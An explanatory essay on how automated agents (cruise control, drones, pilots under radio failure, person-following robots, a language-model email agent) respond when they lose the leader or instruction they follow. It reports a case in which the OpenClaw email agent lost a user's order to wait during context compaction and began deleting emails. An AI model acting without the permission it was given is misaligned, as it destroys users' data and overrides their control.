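# What an AI agent should do when it loses the leader, user or instruction it was following

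## What it means for an agent to lose its reference

Many automated agents follow something outside themselves. A car on adaptive cruise control keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, a drone flies where its pilot steers it, and a language model sorting someone's email follows the instructions that person typed. An agent here is any system that acts by itself towards a goal, however simple. Its reference is the leader, user, signal or instruction that currently determines what it does. An agent usually also has a default goal, which it pursues when no reference overrides or restricts that goal. A reference loss occurs when the reference leaves, stops communicating, becomes unreadable or is lost from the agent's memory. The agent is still running, and often still moving, so something else has to determine what it does next.

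### Three cases

*Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a typical adaptive cruise control. When the system detects no vehicle ahead in the lane, it holds the speed the driver has set. When it detects a slower vehicle, it keeps a chosen time gap behind it. The reference is the vehicle ahead, and the default goal is the set speed. If the vehicle ahead leaves the lane (a cut-out), the system has only the set speed to follow and the lane looks empty, so the car accelerates. A Tesla did this in Culver City, California, in January 2018, just before it hit a parked fire truck.

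PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, describes what a drone does when it loses its radio link. Under manual control, the drone keeps flying on the last known stick position for a short set time. It then normally hovers or circles for a while in case the link comes back, and after that does what its operator chose beforehand, such as flying home or landing. The reference here is the pilot's stick commands. The drone has almost no default goal, because in manual flight the software keeps the aircraft stable but has no destination of its own, though on a programmed mission it would have the stored route. After losing the link, the drone still has the last command, its estimate of its own position, and the fallback, meaning the behaviour arranged in advance for use after a reference loss.

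The third case is an email agent that Summer Yue describes in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent program built around a language model, to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". That instruction was the reference, and the default goal was a tidy inbox. The inbox was so large that the program had to shorten its record of the conversation, and the instruction was lost in the process. The agent still had the goal of tidying and the tools to do it, so it began deleting emails.

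### Targets and limits

A reference can set a target (fly left, go to this address), and it can limit what the agent may do on the way to a target it already has. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of limit a side constraint when the agent is a language model. It defines a side constraint as a standing instruction from the user whose removal leaves the main task goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable or preferred. In one of its examples, the user wants an email sent to Sarah about running late, but wants to see the draft first. An agent that loses the instruction about the draft still has the task of sending the email.

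Yue's instruction was a side constraint in this sense. A slow car ahead is also one, though a little less obviously. The cruise control already has a target speed, and the leader matters only while it is slower than that, so it just caps the car's speed. A drone pilot provides both a goal and a constraint, because the same stick movements set the course and keep the aircraft out of the trees.

Losing a limit is harder to notice than losing a target, which leaves the agent with nothing to follow. An agent that loses a limit still has a complete task and fewer obstacles than before. It may even seem to an onlooker to be working better, because the car speeds up or the inbox empties.

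### How references go missing

A reference departs when it still exists but no longer has the right relation to the agent, such as when the lead vehicle changes lanes. The departure can be useful information, because drivers often leave a lane for a reason that also applies to the car behind.

When signals stop arriving, the sender may have failed, or the sender may be fine and the link broken. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term "lost link" for drones, and distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot. Only an uplink failure takes away the drone's reference. If only the downlink fails, the pilot can't see the drone's status, but the drone still has orders to follow. The FAA also includes the response in its definition, under which an aircraft that loses its link "will perform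 a predictable or planned maneuver".

Corruption is harder to spot because the agent still receives data. PX4 can compare two satellite-navigation receivers, and by default it counts them as diverging when they disagree by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. In flight, the disagreement must last two seconds. The comparison shows that at least one receiver is wrong, but not which one.

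Sometimes a person removes the reference on purpose. A user who types "go ahead" lifts an earlier order to wait, and an agent that then tried to restore that order would be disobeying. Wang and colleagues treat a side constraint as binding only until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. When an agent forgets an instruction, however, the user still wants it followed and would repeat it if asked.

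Loss also differs from replacement, in which a new reference takes over. A car whose leader turns off the road may start following another vehicle further ahead. PX4 declares a loss of manual control only when none of the configured controllers is available, so switching to a second working controller does not count as a loss. Unlike loss alone, replacement raises the question of who has the authority to give the new orders.

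Any of these losses can be detected or silent. A loss is silent if the agent does not register it. The drone detects its loss as soon as the set time runs out. The email agent's loss was silent because the model received a shorter conversation with no visible gap. The car's case falls between the two. Its software registered that there was no longer a vehicle ahead, which is why it accelerated, but it treated an empty lane as an ordinary condition. Detecting a loss helps only if a designer has specified a response to it.

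### Heartbeats and timeouts

The usual way to detect that a sender has gone silent is a heartbeat, a signal it sends at regular intervals to show that it is still there. If the next heartbeat doesn't arrive within a set time of the last one, called the timeout, the receiver treats the reference as lost. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) describes this scheme as common practice and proposes three basic measures for judging it. Detection time is the time from a real failure until the receiver begins to suspect it permanently. Mistake recurrence time is the time from one false alarm to the next, and mistake duration is how long a false alarm lasts. A shorter timeout reduces detection time but causes more false alarms, because the receiver can't tell a few lost heartbeats in a row from a failure.

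Suppose a pilot's station sends one heartbeat a second. The radio link loses 5% of them, each independently of the others, and the rest arrive without delay. The drone raises the alarm after three misses in a row. A false alarm then begins whenever one heartbeat arrives and the next three do not, and the probability of that sequence is

0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000119.

One second divided by this probability is about 8,400 seconds, so the drone raises a false alarm about every 2.3 hours. This calculation uses a theorem by Chen and colleagues, restated in Sotoma and Madeira's *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003). If heartbeats are not delayed, the theorem's formula for the average time between false alarms reduces to h / ((1 − p) × pᵏ), where h is the time between heartbeats, p is the probability of losing one, and k is the number of misses that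 triggers the alarm.

If the drone waits for five misses, false alarms come about every 39 days. Each extra miss makes them 20 times rarer, but the drone takes one second longer to detect a real loss. At 10 metres a second, the drone flies another 20 metres in the two extra seconds, following a command that nobody is giving any more.

This benefit depends mostly on the assumption that heartbeats are lost independently. Sotoma and Madeira point out that losses very commonly come in bursts on some networks, especially long-distance ones. If the average loss stays at 5% but each lost heartbeat raises the chance of losing the next one to 50%, each extra miss only doubles the interval between false alarms, and the 39 days shrink to under 11 minutes.

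| Misses before the alarm | Longest wait after a real failure | Time between false alarms, independent losses | Time between false alarms, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 seconds | 2.3 hours | 2 min 40 s |
| 4 | 4 seconds | 47 hours | 5 min 20 s |
| 5 | 5 seconds | 39 days | 10 min 40 s |

Real links also delay messages, which can make the common scheme slow to detect a failure. Its timer starts when a heartbeat arrives, so if the sender fails just after sending one that is badly delayed, the receiver waits for the whole delay plus the timeout. Chen and colleagues instead have the receiver check at fixed times, derived from the sending schedule, whether a recent enough heartbeat has arrived. If the sender's and receiver's clocks agree, this limits detection time however slow the link is.

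The numbers in the example are close to ordinary practice. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, which documents a messaging standard for drones, gives one heartbeat a second as typical on radio links, with a disconnection after four or five missed heartbeats. If heartbeats are lost independently of one another, the average false alarm lasts about a second, because the next heartbeat usually gets through. If the drone hovers for a few seconds before heading home, most false alarms will end before it leaves.

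A heartbeat shows only that the software sending it is running. *Heartbeat Watchdog*, by the developers of MAVSDK, a programming library for communicating with drones, explains that the library keeps sending heartbeats even if the application using it has hung. This is a silent loss, because the drone still receives a healthy signal when no one is in charge. The library includes a timer, off by default, that stops the heartbeats unless the application keeps checking in. The timer works only if the check-in comes from a part of the program that stops when the rest is stuck.

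### Context windows and compaction

A user gives an instruction in a chat once, and no regular signal follows to confirm that it still applies. The agent has to remember it, and a language model's memory is mostly text. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. The window holds the user's messages, the model's replies, and the documents and search results that the model's tools bring in. At each turn the model receives the earlier conversation again along with the latest message, so an instruction from an hour ago still guides the model only because its words are still in the window.

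Anthropic's current models mostly have context windows of one million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. An agent working through a large inbox can fill even that. When the window is nearly full, the software around the model can use context compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction* guide, the model writes the summary once the token count passes a threshold (150,000 by default). The software then drops the messages before the summary, and the model continues from there.

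Much therefore depends on what goes into the summary. Anthropic's default prompt describes the summary as a way to provide continuity so that the model can keep making progress on the task. It lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." as things to write down, along with anything else that would be helpful. That could cover a limit set by the user, but the model writing the summary decides whether to include it. Wang and colleagues observe that compaction tools generally favour the continuity of the task in this way. A side constraint is easier to leave out than a target, because the summary would make little sense without the target but still reads as complete without the constraint.

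The summariser may not receive the whole conversation. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* documentation, automatic compaction in a million-token window starts at 750,000 tokens, but the program gives the summariser at most 160,000 characters of conversation, which is about 40,000 tokens, or roughly a twentieth. When the history is too long to fit, the developers now reserve a quarter of this space for the user's older messages, on the grounds that these carry the requests and corrections, and the program trims each to 2,000 characters. The most recent messages stay in the conversation word for word. The full history stays on disk, but the model does not receive that copy on its next turn, so the agent can lose an instruction that is still saved on the same computer.

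### Four responses

An agent that loses its reference can respond in four broad ways. It can return to its default goal, the one it would have had with no reference. It can coast, acting on the last known reference for a limited time. It can enter a safe state, where it can remain without causing serious harm. Or it can escalate, passing the decision to a human or another authority above it. A single fallback may use several of these in sequence, as when a PX4 drone briefly keeps following the last stick position, hovers, and then lands.

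## The case for returning to the default goal

The simplest response to a reference loss is to carry on with the job. A car whose leader has turned off the road goes back to its set speed, and an airliner with a failed radio flies on towards its destination. Most losses are harmless, so an agent that treated every loss as an emergency would be wrong nearly every time. Lead vehicles often change lanes because their exit is coming up, and a drone that misses a few heartbeat signals usually receives the next one.

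Xiao, Wang and Van Arem (2017), in *Realistic car-following models for microscopic simulation*, simulated such routine lane changes. They ran strings of four cars on ordinary adaptive cruise control, and strings of ten that also exchanged data by radio. Up to three cars left each string after opening a gap at a comfortable rate. No car hit another and no collision warning went off, whatever the speed, the gap or the order of leaving. But these were easy cases, because the first car always stayed in the lane, so every follower soon had a new leader, and no car moved aside to reveal a parked truck.

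An agent also needs no new authority to return to its default goal, because a person with the right to decide has already approved it. The driver chose the set speed for a clear road, and the airline filed the flight plan before any controller spoke to the crew. An agent that instead works out what its absent leader would have wanted is guessing. Returning to the default goal also helps bystanders predict what the agent will do. Drivers expect a car with an open lane to speed up, and braking would surprise them.

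Needless braking is itself a hazard. Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine, reported in 2019 that more than 80 drivers of Nissan's Rogue had complained to US regulators about automatic emergency brakes that came on unprompted. Ten of them said the road ahead was clear. A car designed to stop whenever its leader changed lanes would also brake needlessly.

### How adaptive cruise control resumes its set speed

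Adaptive cruise control is the clearest design of this kind, because its default goal stays active the whole time. The car keeps computing two accelerations. One comes from a speed rule, which uses only the set speed:

a = k × (V − v)

Here V is the set speed, v is the car's own speed, and k determines how quickly the car corrects the difference. Xiao and colleagues use k = 0.4 per second, so a car going 10 m/s below the set speed accelerates at 4 m/s².

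The other acceleration comes from a gap rule:

a = k₁ × (g − T × v) + k₂ × (u − v)

In this formula, g is the distance to the vehicle ahead, u is that vehicle's speed, and T is the time gap the driver has chosen. The first term compares the actual distance with the desired one, T × v, which grows with speed. The second depends on the difference in speed, so the car starts to brake before the gap has shrunk much. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) says that a constant time gap is the most common strategy in these systems and that the international standard, ISO 15622, gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

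Manufacturers keep their control software secret, so researchers have to infer the constants from how cars behave. Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data*, drove four production Infinitis in a row through a programmed series of speed changes. With T at 1.1 seconds, the gap rule matched the measured speeds best when k₁ was 0.23 and k₂ was 0.07. The cars also limited acceleration to 1 m/s² and braking to 2.8 m/s².

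The car now has two values to choose from, and in *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* (2016), Bernsteiner has it use the smaller. P. G. Gipps used the same idea in a 1981 model of human drivers. *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021) explains that a driver in Gipps' model works out one speed for a free road and another that would avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, then drives at the lower one.

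Suppose a driver sets a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and comes up behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s. Once the car is following it steadily, the gap is 1.1 × 20 = 22 metres. The table combines the constants above with the rule of taking the smaller acceleration.

| Situation | Speed rule (m/s²) | Gap rule (m/s²) | What the car does (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and leader both at 20 m/s, 22 m apart | 4 | 0 | 0 |
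| Leader slows to 18 m/s, gap shrinks to 20 m | 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Leader leaves, car still at 20 m/s | 4 | no result | 1 (the limit) |
| Car at 30 m/s, leader 40 m ahead at 32 m/s | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |

While the car follows steadily at 20 m/s, the speed rule gives 4 m/s², but the car doesn't accelerate because the gap rule gives zero. When the leader leaves, g and u no longer have values, so the gap rule drops out and only the speed rule's 4 m/s² remains. The limit cuts this to 1 m/s². The car accelerates at that rate for 7.5 seconds, covering about 178 metres, until it is close enough to the set speed for the speed rule to give less than 1 m/s². The software needs no special instruction for losing a leader, because the remaining calculation already returns the car to its default.

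In the last row, the gap rule would let the car speed up to follow a faster vehicle, but the speed rule gives zero, so the car stays at 30 m/s.

A real design has to stop the car from switching back and forth between rules when the leader is near the edge of sensor range. SUMO's *ACC*, part of the manual for a traffic simulator, describes one way to do this. The simulated car returns to its set speed when the vehicle ahead is more than 120 metres away, and starts closing up on it again when the distance falls below 100 metres. Between those distances, it keeps following the rule it was already using.

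Continuing to follow a distant leader also has drawbacks. In *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, Shang and Wang (2026) gradually blend the rule for following the car ahead with the rule for holding a set speed, instead of switching between them. They vary the distance at which the speed rule starts to dominate and conclude that this distance is too large in commercial cars. In their simulations, shortening it raised the number of vehicles a lane could carry by up to 58.6% and cut variations in speed by up to 39.7%. This suggests that returning to the default goal sooner helps everybody in the queue, at least in ordinary traffic.

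### Pilots who lose radio contact

Air traffic controllers tell pilots who fly on instruments which route to take and how high to fly. If the radio fails, the pilot can no longer receive these instructions while flying at several hundred kilometres an hour, often in cloud, and an airliner can't stop and wait for them. The US rule for this situation is section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.185), which eCFR's *IFR operations* sets out in full.

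In weather clear enough to fly by sight, the pilot must continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. This also applies if the aircraft later flies out of cloud. A pilot who can see other aircraft can avoid them without a controller's help.

In cloud, the pilot flies on, and the regulation gives an order of routes:

1. The route in the last clearance from air traffic control.
2. If the controller was steering the aircraft by giving it headings, a direct line to the point, route or airway that the controller had said the headings were for.
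3. If the pilot has no assigned route, the one the controller had said to expect.
4. Failing that, the route in the flight plan.

For altitude, the pilot takes the highest of three figures: the last assigned altitude, the minimum for instrument flight on that stretch, and any altitude the controller had said to expect. Suppose the controller assigned 5,000 feet and mentioned no other altitude, and the minimums on the next three stretches are 4,000, 7,000 and 4,500 feet. The pilot flies the first at 5,000, climbs to 7,000 for the second, and returns to 5,000 for the third. Cruise control takes the lowest of its candidate accelerations and the pilot takes the highest of the candidate altitudes because, in both cases, the designers knew in advance which direction was safer.

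The regulation also fixes the timing. A clearance runs only to a point called the clearance limit. If an approach to the airport begins there, the pilot starts down as close as possible to the time the controller promised further instructions. If the controller gave no time, the pilot uses the estimated time of arrival, worked out from the flight plan and any changes agreed with the controller. A flight due at 15:40 that reaches the point at 15:32 then waits eight minutes. If no approach begins at the clearance limit, the pilot leaves it at the promised time (or immediately, if there was none), flies to a point where an approach does begin, and times the descent in the same way.

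An eight-minute wait with a broken radio makes sense because the controller can't ask the pilot anything and has other aircraft to keep clear. The FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* tells pilots that controllers will provide their service on the basis that the pilot is following 91.185. If the silent aircraft keeps to the published route, altitude and time, the controller can move everyone else out of its way. A pilot who improvised a better route might well collide with an aircraft the controller had just moved. The pilot also announces the radio failure by setting the transponder, which replies to radar, to code 7600, and keeps trying to get through on other frequencies.

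The FAA says it is "virtually impossible" to write procedures for every possible situation. It expects pilots to use good judgement in situations the regulation doesn't cover, and reminds them that in an emergency they may depart from the rules as far as the emergency requires.

Under this rule, the overall goal is still the one in the flight plan, and the pilot keeps whichever of the controller's instructions still help to reach it. This differs from a pure return to the default goal because the last clearance takes priority over the flight plan. It also differs from coasting, which is brief, because the pilot carries on all the way to a landing. For example, if the controller had told a pilot to fly due west to join an airway and the radio then fails, the pilot goes straight to the airway instead of continuing west. The heading was only a means of reaching the airway, and without a controller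 to end it, it could take the aircraft almost anywhere. The pilot can go straight to the airway because the controller gave the purpose along with the command.

### Acting on the commander's intent

Armies generally give the purpose along with the command. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* (2023) defines commander's intent as a short, clear statement of an operation's purpose, the end state the commander wants, and what the unit must accomplish, but not how to accomplish it. If orders stop arriving, subordinates can still use the intent and what they see around them to decide what to do. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, an order needs enough detail for subordinates to follow the plan without the commander, and must leave them enough freedom to use their own initiative.

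The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command, traces the approach to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke believed that no plan can be relied on beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders. The manual also says that subordinates should understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. A lieutenant who loses contact with the captain then knows what the captain was supposed to achieve for the battalion.

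In an extreme example from the US Air Force, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb was on the US east coast with seven helicopters on 11 September 2001 when the crews received the order "go help Americans". For the next seven days they flew missions to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking headquarters for anything more. The order was enough because the crews were highly trained and nobody could misread its purpose.

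The opposite failure occurred near the Bosnian town of Bihac in March 1994, when French troops serving with the United Nations came under artillery fire. Two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help, but the UN official whose approval they needed took several hours to decide. By the time permission came, weather and communications problems had arisen, the crews had difficulty finding the targets again, and commanders cancelled the mission. Many French soldiers had been injured in the meantime. The incident shows the harm that waiting can do when the situation keeps changing, although it was not a reference loss, because the aircraft had not lost contact with anyone.

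Commander's intent leaves the method open, whereas 91.185 fixes it almost to the minute. This is because a controller uses a silent aircraft's predictability to protect it, while an enemy would use a unit's predictability to target it. During the bombing of Hanoi in 1972, planners in Nebraska repeatedly sent B-52s in from the same direction, at the same altitude and out by the same routes, and the North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of them. A military default therefore has to be one that the unit's own side can predict but others can't, and a shared purpose achieves this better than a shared timetable.

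### When the default goal is wrong

The pilot's rule and the commander's intent are both written for when contact is lost, and the other parties know them. Regulators wrote 91.185 for pilots who can't hear a controller, and controllers have read it too. The US Air Force tells commanders to expect dispersed units to lose contact, and to settle who may decide what before the operation starts.

Cruise control has only the second of these. Other drivers can guess that the car will speed up, but nobody chose the set speed with the loss of a leader in mind. The Tesla in Culver City hit the fire truck while accelerating from 21 mph towards a set speed of 80 mph, which its driver had chosen about five minutes earlier. The main objection to the whole approach is that a default written for ordinary operation assumes ordinary conditions, and the event that removed the reference may also have ended them.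 The US Air Force similarly considers orders built on intent most effective when the assumptions behind the intent are likely to stay valid.

The argument from authority weakens in the same way. The driver chose the set speed for an empty lane, so the car needs no further permission to return to it. Yue gave the email agent its goal together with an order to wait, and never approved the goal without that order. Under military doctrine, acting on a commander's intent gives subordinates no authority beyond what the commander could lawfully delegate and did delegate.

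It also isn't enough that most losses are harmless. Let q be the share of losses after which the default is dangerous, H the harm it then does, and C the cost of a needless stop. If stopping always prevents the harm, resuming the default costs q × H per loss on average and stopping costs (1 − q) × C. Resuming is the better policy only if

q < C / (C + H).

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, returning to the default goal is better than stopping only if it is dangerous in fewer than about one in 10,000 cases. A default that is safe 99% of the time is dangerous about 100 times too often. The bar is lower for an airliner in cloud, because it can't stop in midair and trying to would be disastrous. Stopping an email agent does almost no harm, since a pause delays its user by a few seconds.

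Defenders of the default can reply that designers can make it cautious. The pilot's rule already includes considerable caution, such as taking the highest altitude and, in clear weather, landing early instead of continuing to the destination. The US Air Force excludes nuclear operations from mission command because they require consistency and leave no room for mistakes.

Cars could have a cautious default too. Shang and Wang give a formula for the distance a car needs in order to avoid a collision if both it and the vehicle ahead brake:

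d = d₀ + v × t + (v² − u²) / (2b)

Here d₀ is the gap at standstill, t is the reaction delay and b is the braking rate. They use the formula to set a minimum distance for handing over to the speed rule, and they assume that the two vehicles are travelling at the same speed, which makes the last term zero. With a standstill gap of 2 metres, a delay of one second and braking at 2.8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 22 metres. If the next thing in the lane is stationary, u is zero and the car needs 93 metres. A cautious design could use the stationary case whenever the car loses its leader, and keep it from speeding up until its sensors had confirmed 93 metres of empty lane.

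This caution would limit a car's speed considerably. Xiao and colleagues give their simulated cars a sensor range of 120 metres, and found it too short for stopping behind a stationary vehicle at high speed unless the driver stepped in. By the formula above, a car with that range that always allowed for a stationary obstacle beyond it would never exceed about 23 m/s (83 km/h), whatever speed its driver had set. Harder braking or longer-range sensors would raise that figure. The sensors must also recognise obstacles within their range, and Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Carrier Management in 2019 that the radars then in use could not distinguish very well between a road sign and a stopped car.

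This kind of caution depends on the car detecting that its leader has gone. An agent that doesn't notice the loss can't respond to it, so the default goal has to be cautious from the start. If Yue's agent had been given the goal of listing emails to delete, with no permission to delete them, the inbox would have stayed intact even after the agent forgot the order to wait.

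## The case for acting briefly on the last known reference

Many reference losses last only a moment. On the drone link described earlier, only one gap in 400 lasts three or more missed heartbeats if losses are independent, and one in four does if they come in bursts. A drone that landed at every gap would rarely finish a flight, and one that returned to a stored route each time would veer between that route and the pilot's course. Coasting, or continuing on the last command, avoids both problems, because a command from a second ago is probably still nearly right.

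Coasting could also suit a car whose leader has just changed lanes. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s and its set speed is 30 m/s. If it holds 20 m/s for three seconds before accelerating, its driver arrives one second later than if it had accelerated immediately. The delay gives the car three seconds to scan the newly visible lane with its sensors before speeding up, although it travels 60 metres in that time.

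### How long the last reference stays usable

Suppose an agent loses contact with its leader and assumes that the leader is still moving at the same speed. If the leader can change its speed by at most a metres per second every second, then after t seconds it may be as far as ½ × a × t² from where the agent assumes it is. An agent that can tolerate an error of m metres can therefore rely on its assumption for

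t = √(2m / a).

Suppose a leader can brake at 6 m/s² and the margin is 12 metres. The square root of 24/6 is 2, so the assumption holds for two seconds. The error grows with the square of the time, so doubling the limit to four seconds requires four times the margin, or 48 metres.

A car 12 metres behind its leader can't safely coast for the full two seconds, though. By then the leader may be going 12 m/s slower, and the follower hasn't started to brake. If both cars brake equally hard and the leader stops completely, a follower that starts braking t seconds late uses up v × t metres of the gap, where v is their shared initial speed. At 20 m/s, a 12-metre gap allows a delay of only 0.6 seconds. The square-root formula suits agents that can stop almost at once, such as a slow indoor robot.

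### Hold the last command or send none

Control engineers have studied a small version of this problem. A controller sends commands by radio to a motor or valve, and some messages never arrive. When one is lost, the device can repeat the last command ("hold") or do nothing until the next message arrives ("zero"). Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two and found that neither is always better.

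His simplest system has a single error, x, which the controller tries to keep at zero:

next x = 1.2 × x + command

The error grows by 20% at every step if nothing corrects it. Suppose it starts at 1, the controller sends −1.2, which brings it to 0, and the next message is lost. The error stays at 0 under the zero rule, but under the hold rule the device applies −1.2 again and the error becomes −1.2, which is further from 0 than at the start. A controller designed for holding therefore has to send gentler commands. With half the messages lost, the best one sends −0.375 times the error instead of −1.2, so it takes longer to bring the error down.

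Holding works better when strong commands are heavily penalized, for instance because they use a lot of fuel. The table applies Schenato's formulas to this system, with a starting error of 1. Each rule is scored by the sum of the squared errors, plus, in the last two columns, ten times the sum of the squared commands. Each rule uses the controller that suits it best.

| Messages lost | Free commands, zero | Free commands, hold | Costly commands, zero | Costly commands, hold |
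|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 8.2 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 26.0 | 41.5 | 45.6 |

When commands are heavily penalized, the best controller corrects the error gradually and its commands change little from one step to the next, so the last command is a good substitute for a missing one. When 60% of messages are lost, long runs of losses become common, the repeated command overshoots, and applying a zero command is better again. Above 69%, neither rule can keep this system stable.

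The last reference is worth following if it was changing slowly compared with the length of the gap, but it is a poor guide if it was a sharp correction that has already achieved its purpose. For example, repeating a drone pilot's steady push forward is safer than repeating a sudden swerve around a tree.

In *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes*, a 2019 study of wireless control, a controller balanced an upright pole by radio, with an update every 20 milliseconds. The pole stayed up even when the researchers deliberately dropped 75% of the messages. The effect of a burst of losses varied greatly with the state of the pole and the last command before the burst. Recovery usually took one to two seconds, with the motor initially at its maximum voltage.

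Schenato also mentions a design in which the controller puts its next several planned commands in each message. If later messages fail to arrive, the device works through the list. The controller thus sets in advance what the device should do during a gap, and the coasting ends when the list runs out. This takes more computing and bandwidth than either simple rule.

### Platoons that lose their radio link

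A platoon is a line of vehicles driving close together, each using radio data from the vehicle ahead. The leader transmits its intended acceleration, so the follower can brake at nearly the same moment, without waiting for its sensors to detect a change in gap or speed. *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control* reports that this signal may account for about 80% of the follower's control action. *Toward Resilient CACC Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Gorospe, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes brief radio outages as inevitable.

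When the radio fails, the follower can still detect the vehicle ahead but is too close for ordinary cruise control and can't open a larger gap instantly. In *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues proposed that, in the meantime, the follower estimate the leader's acceleration from its own sensors and use the estimate in place of the missing signal.

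The gap rule for cruise control shows why even a rough estimate helps. Let the car add F times the leader's acceleration to that rule, where F is the share of the acceleration that its estimate captures. If delays are ignored, a change of speed doesn't grow as it passes from one car to the next as long as

k₁ × T² + 2 × k₂ × T ≥ 2 × (1 − F).

With the constants measured on the production Infinitis (k₁ = 0.23 and k₂ = 0.07), a car with no estimate of its leader's acceleration needs a time gap T of about 2.7 seconds, while a car whose estimate captures 80% of that acceleration needs only about 1 second.

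Ploeg and colleagues used a different controller, accounted for delays, and found the same pattern. The shortest time gap that kept disturbances from growing was about 0.25 seconds with a working radio, 1.2 seconds with the estimate and 3.2 seconds with ordinary cruise control. These gaps prevent a small slowdown from turning into hard braking further back, but they don't guarantee that a car can stop in an emergency.

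At 25 m/s (90 km/h), widening the gap from 0.25 seconds to 1.2 seconds adds about 24 metres. A follower that gently slows and then returns to its old speed, both at 1 m/s², needs about 10 seconds to open that space. It needs about 17 seconds to reach a gap of 3.2 seconds, so the estimate shortens both the vulnerable period and the final gap. The later paper *d-CACC for Vehicle Platoons Lacking Acceleration Signal* (Silva de Abreu, de Oliveira and de Oliveira Souza, 2024) also replaces the transmitted acceleration with an estimate.

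### Robots that lose the person they follow

A robot that follows a person through a building loses sight of them whenever they turn a corner or someone else walks between them. The simplest response uses only the last place the robot saw the person. In *FollowMe* (2023), the robot turns on the spot towards that place, for at most one full turn. *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes the same search.

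Other robots also use the person's last movements. The robot in *An Architecture for Person-Following using Active Target Search* (Kim, Arduengo and colleagues, 2018) predicts the person's path and drives to a spot with a good view of it. Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *RPF-Search*, with 100 runs in each of three simulated buildings and 180 seconds to find the person.

| Search method | Factory | Hospital | Bookstore |
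|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the last seen place and turn | 34% | 32% | 58% |
| Go to the predicted place | 80% | 49% | 50% |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Prediction helped greatly in the factory, but in the small bookstore it did slightly worse than going to the place where the person was last seen. A wrong prediction can send the robot away from a person who is still nearby. Ye and colleagues' method treats the predicted path as a set of probabilities and revises them as the robot maps the building. It also uses a limit on walking speed, 1.5 m/s in their settings, to rule out places the person couldn't have reached yet. After four seconds, for example, the robot can ignore anywhere more than 6 metres' walk from where the person disappeared. Without this rule, the success rate in the factory fell from 100% to 68%.

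*Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (Gupta, Gideon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that coasts for up to five seconds. When its laser scanner loses the person, the robot assumes that they are still walking in the same direction at the same speed. If the scanner hasn't found them again within that time, the robot drops this track. Over longer periods, the predicted path would run through walls, so the robot instead uses a map of the corridors and information about which side people usually walk on.

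If the robot has a clear view straight ahead at a junction and nobody is there, the person has probably turned, so it searches the side corridor. In trials with 4 to 11 people around, the robot found its target again after five of seven major losses (71.4%), which lasted one to seven seconds. Seven losses are too few to give a reliable success rate.

### Training with a demonstrator who vanishes

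Engineers wrote the coasting rules for these robots and platoons. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead asked whether an agent could learn to carry on by itself after its leader had gone (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*). They placed agents in a simulated 3D landscape of coloured spheres. An agent gained a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost one for a mistake. Nobody told it the order, which changed between episodes. With five spheres, a random guess had a one in twelve chance of being right.

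A scripted demonstrator knew the order, and the agent could follow it. During training, the demonstrator appeared and disappeared at random. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, the demonstrator had a fixed probability of switching between visible and hidden at each time step. An agent that only followed scored nothing while the demonstrator was hidden, so there was an incentive to remember the route.

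The researchers measured how much an agent gained from the demonstrator as

½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E.

Here E is the demonstrator's score, and the three A's are the agent's scores with the demonstrator present throughout, absent throughout, and present only for the first half. A pure follower earns the full score in the first case, nothing in the second and half in the third, which gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route approaches 1. On new landscapes with four spheres and no obstacles, the best agent reached 0.85.

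Agents that had trained with a permanent demonstrator couldn't continue once it left. Those whose demonstrator had disappeared at random during training kept visiting the spheres in the right order for several stretches of 900 steps, although each training episode had lasted only 1,800 steps. They were clearly copying the demonstrator, because each order worked equally well in reverse, yet in 1,000 trials the agent always went round in the direction it had seen.

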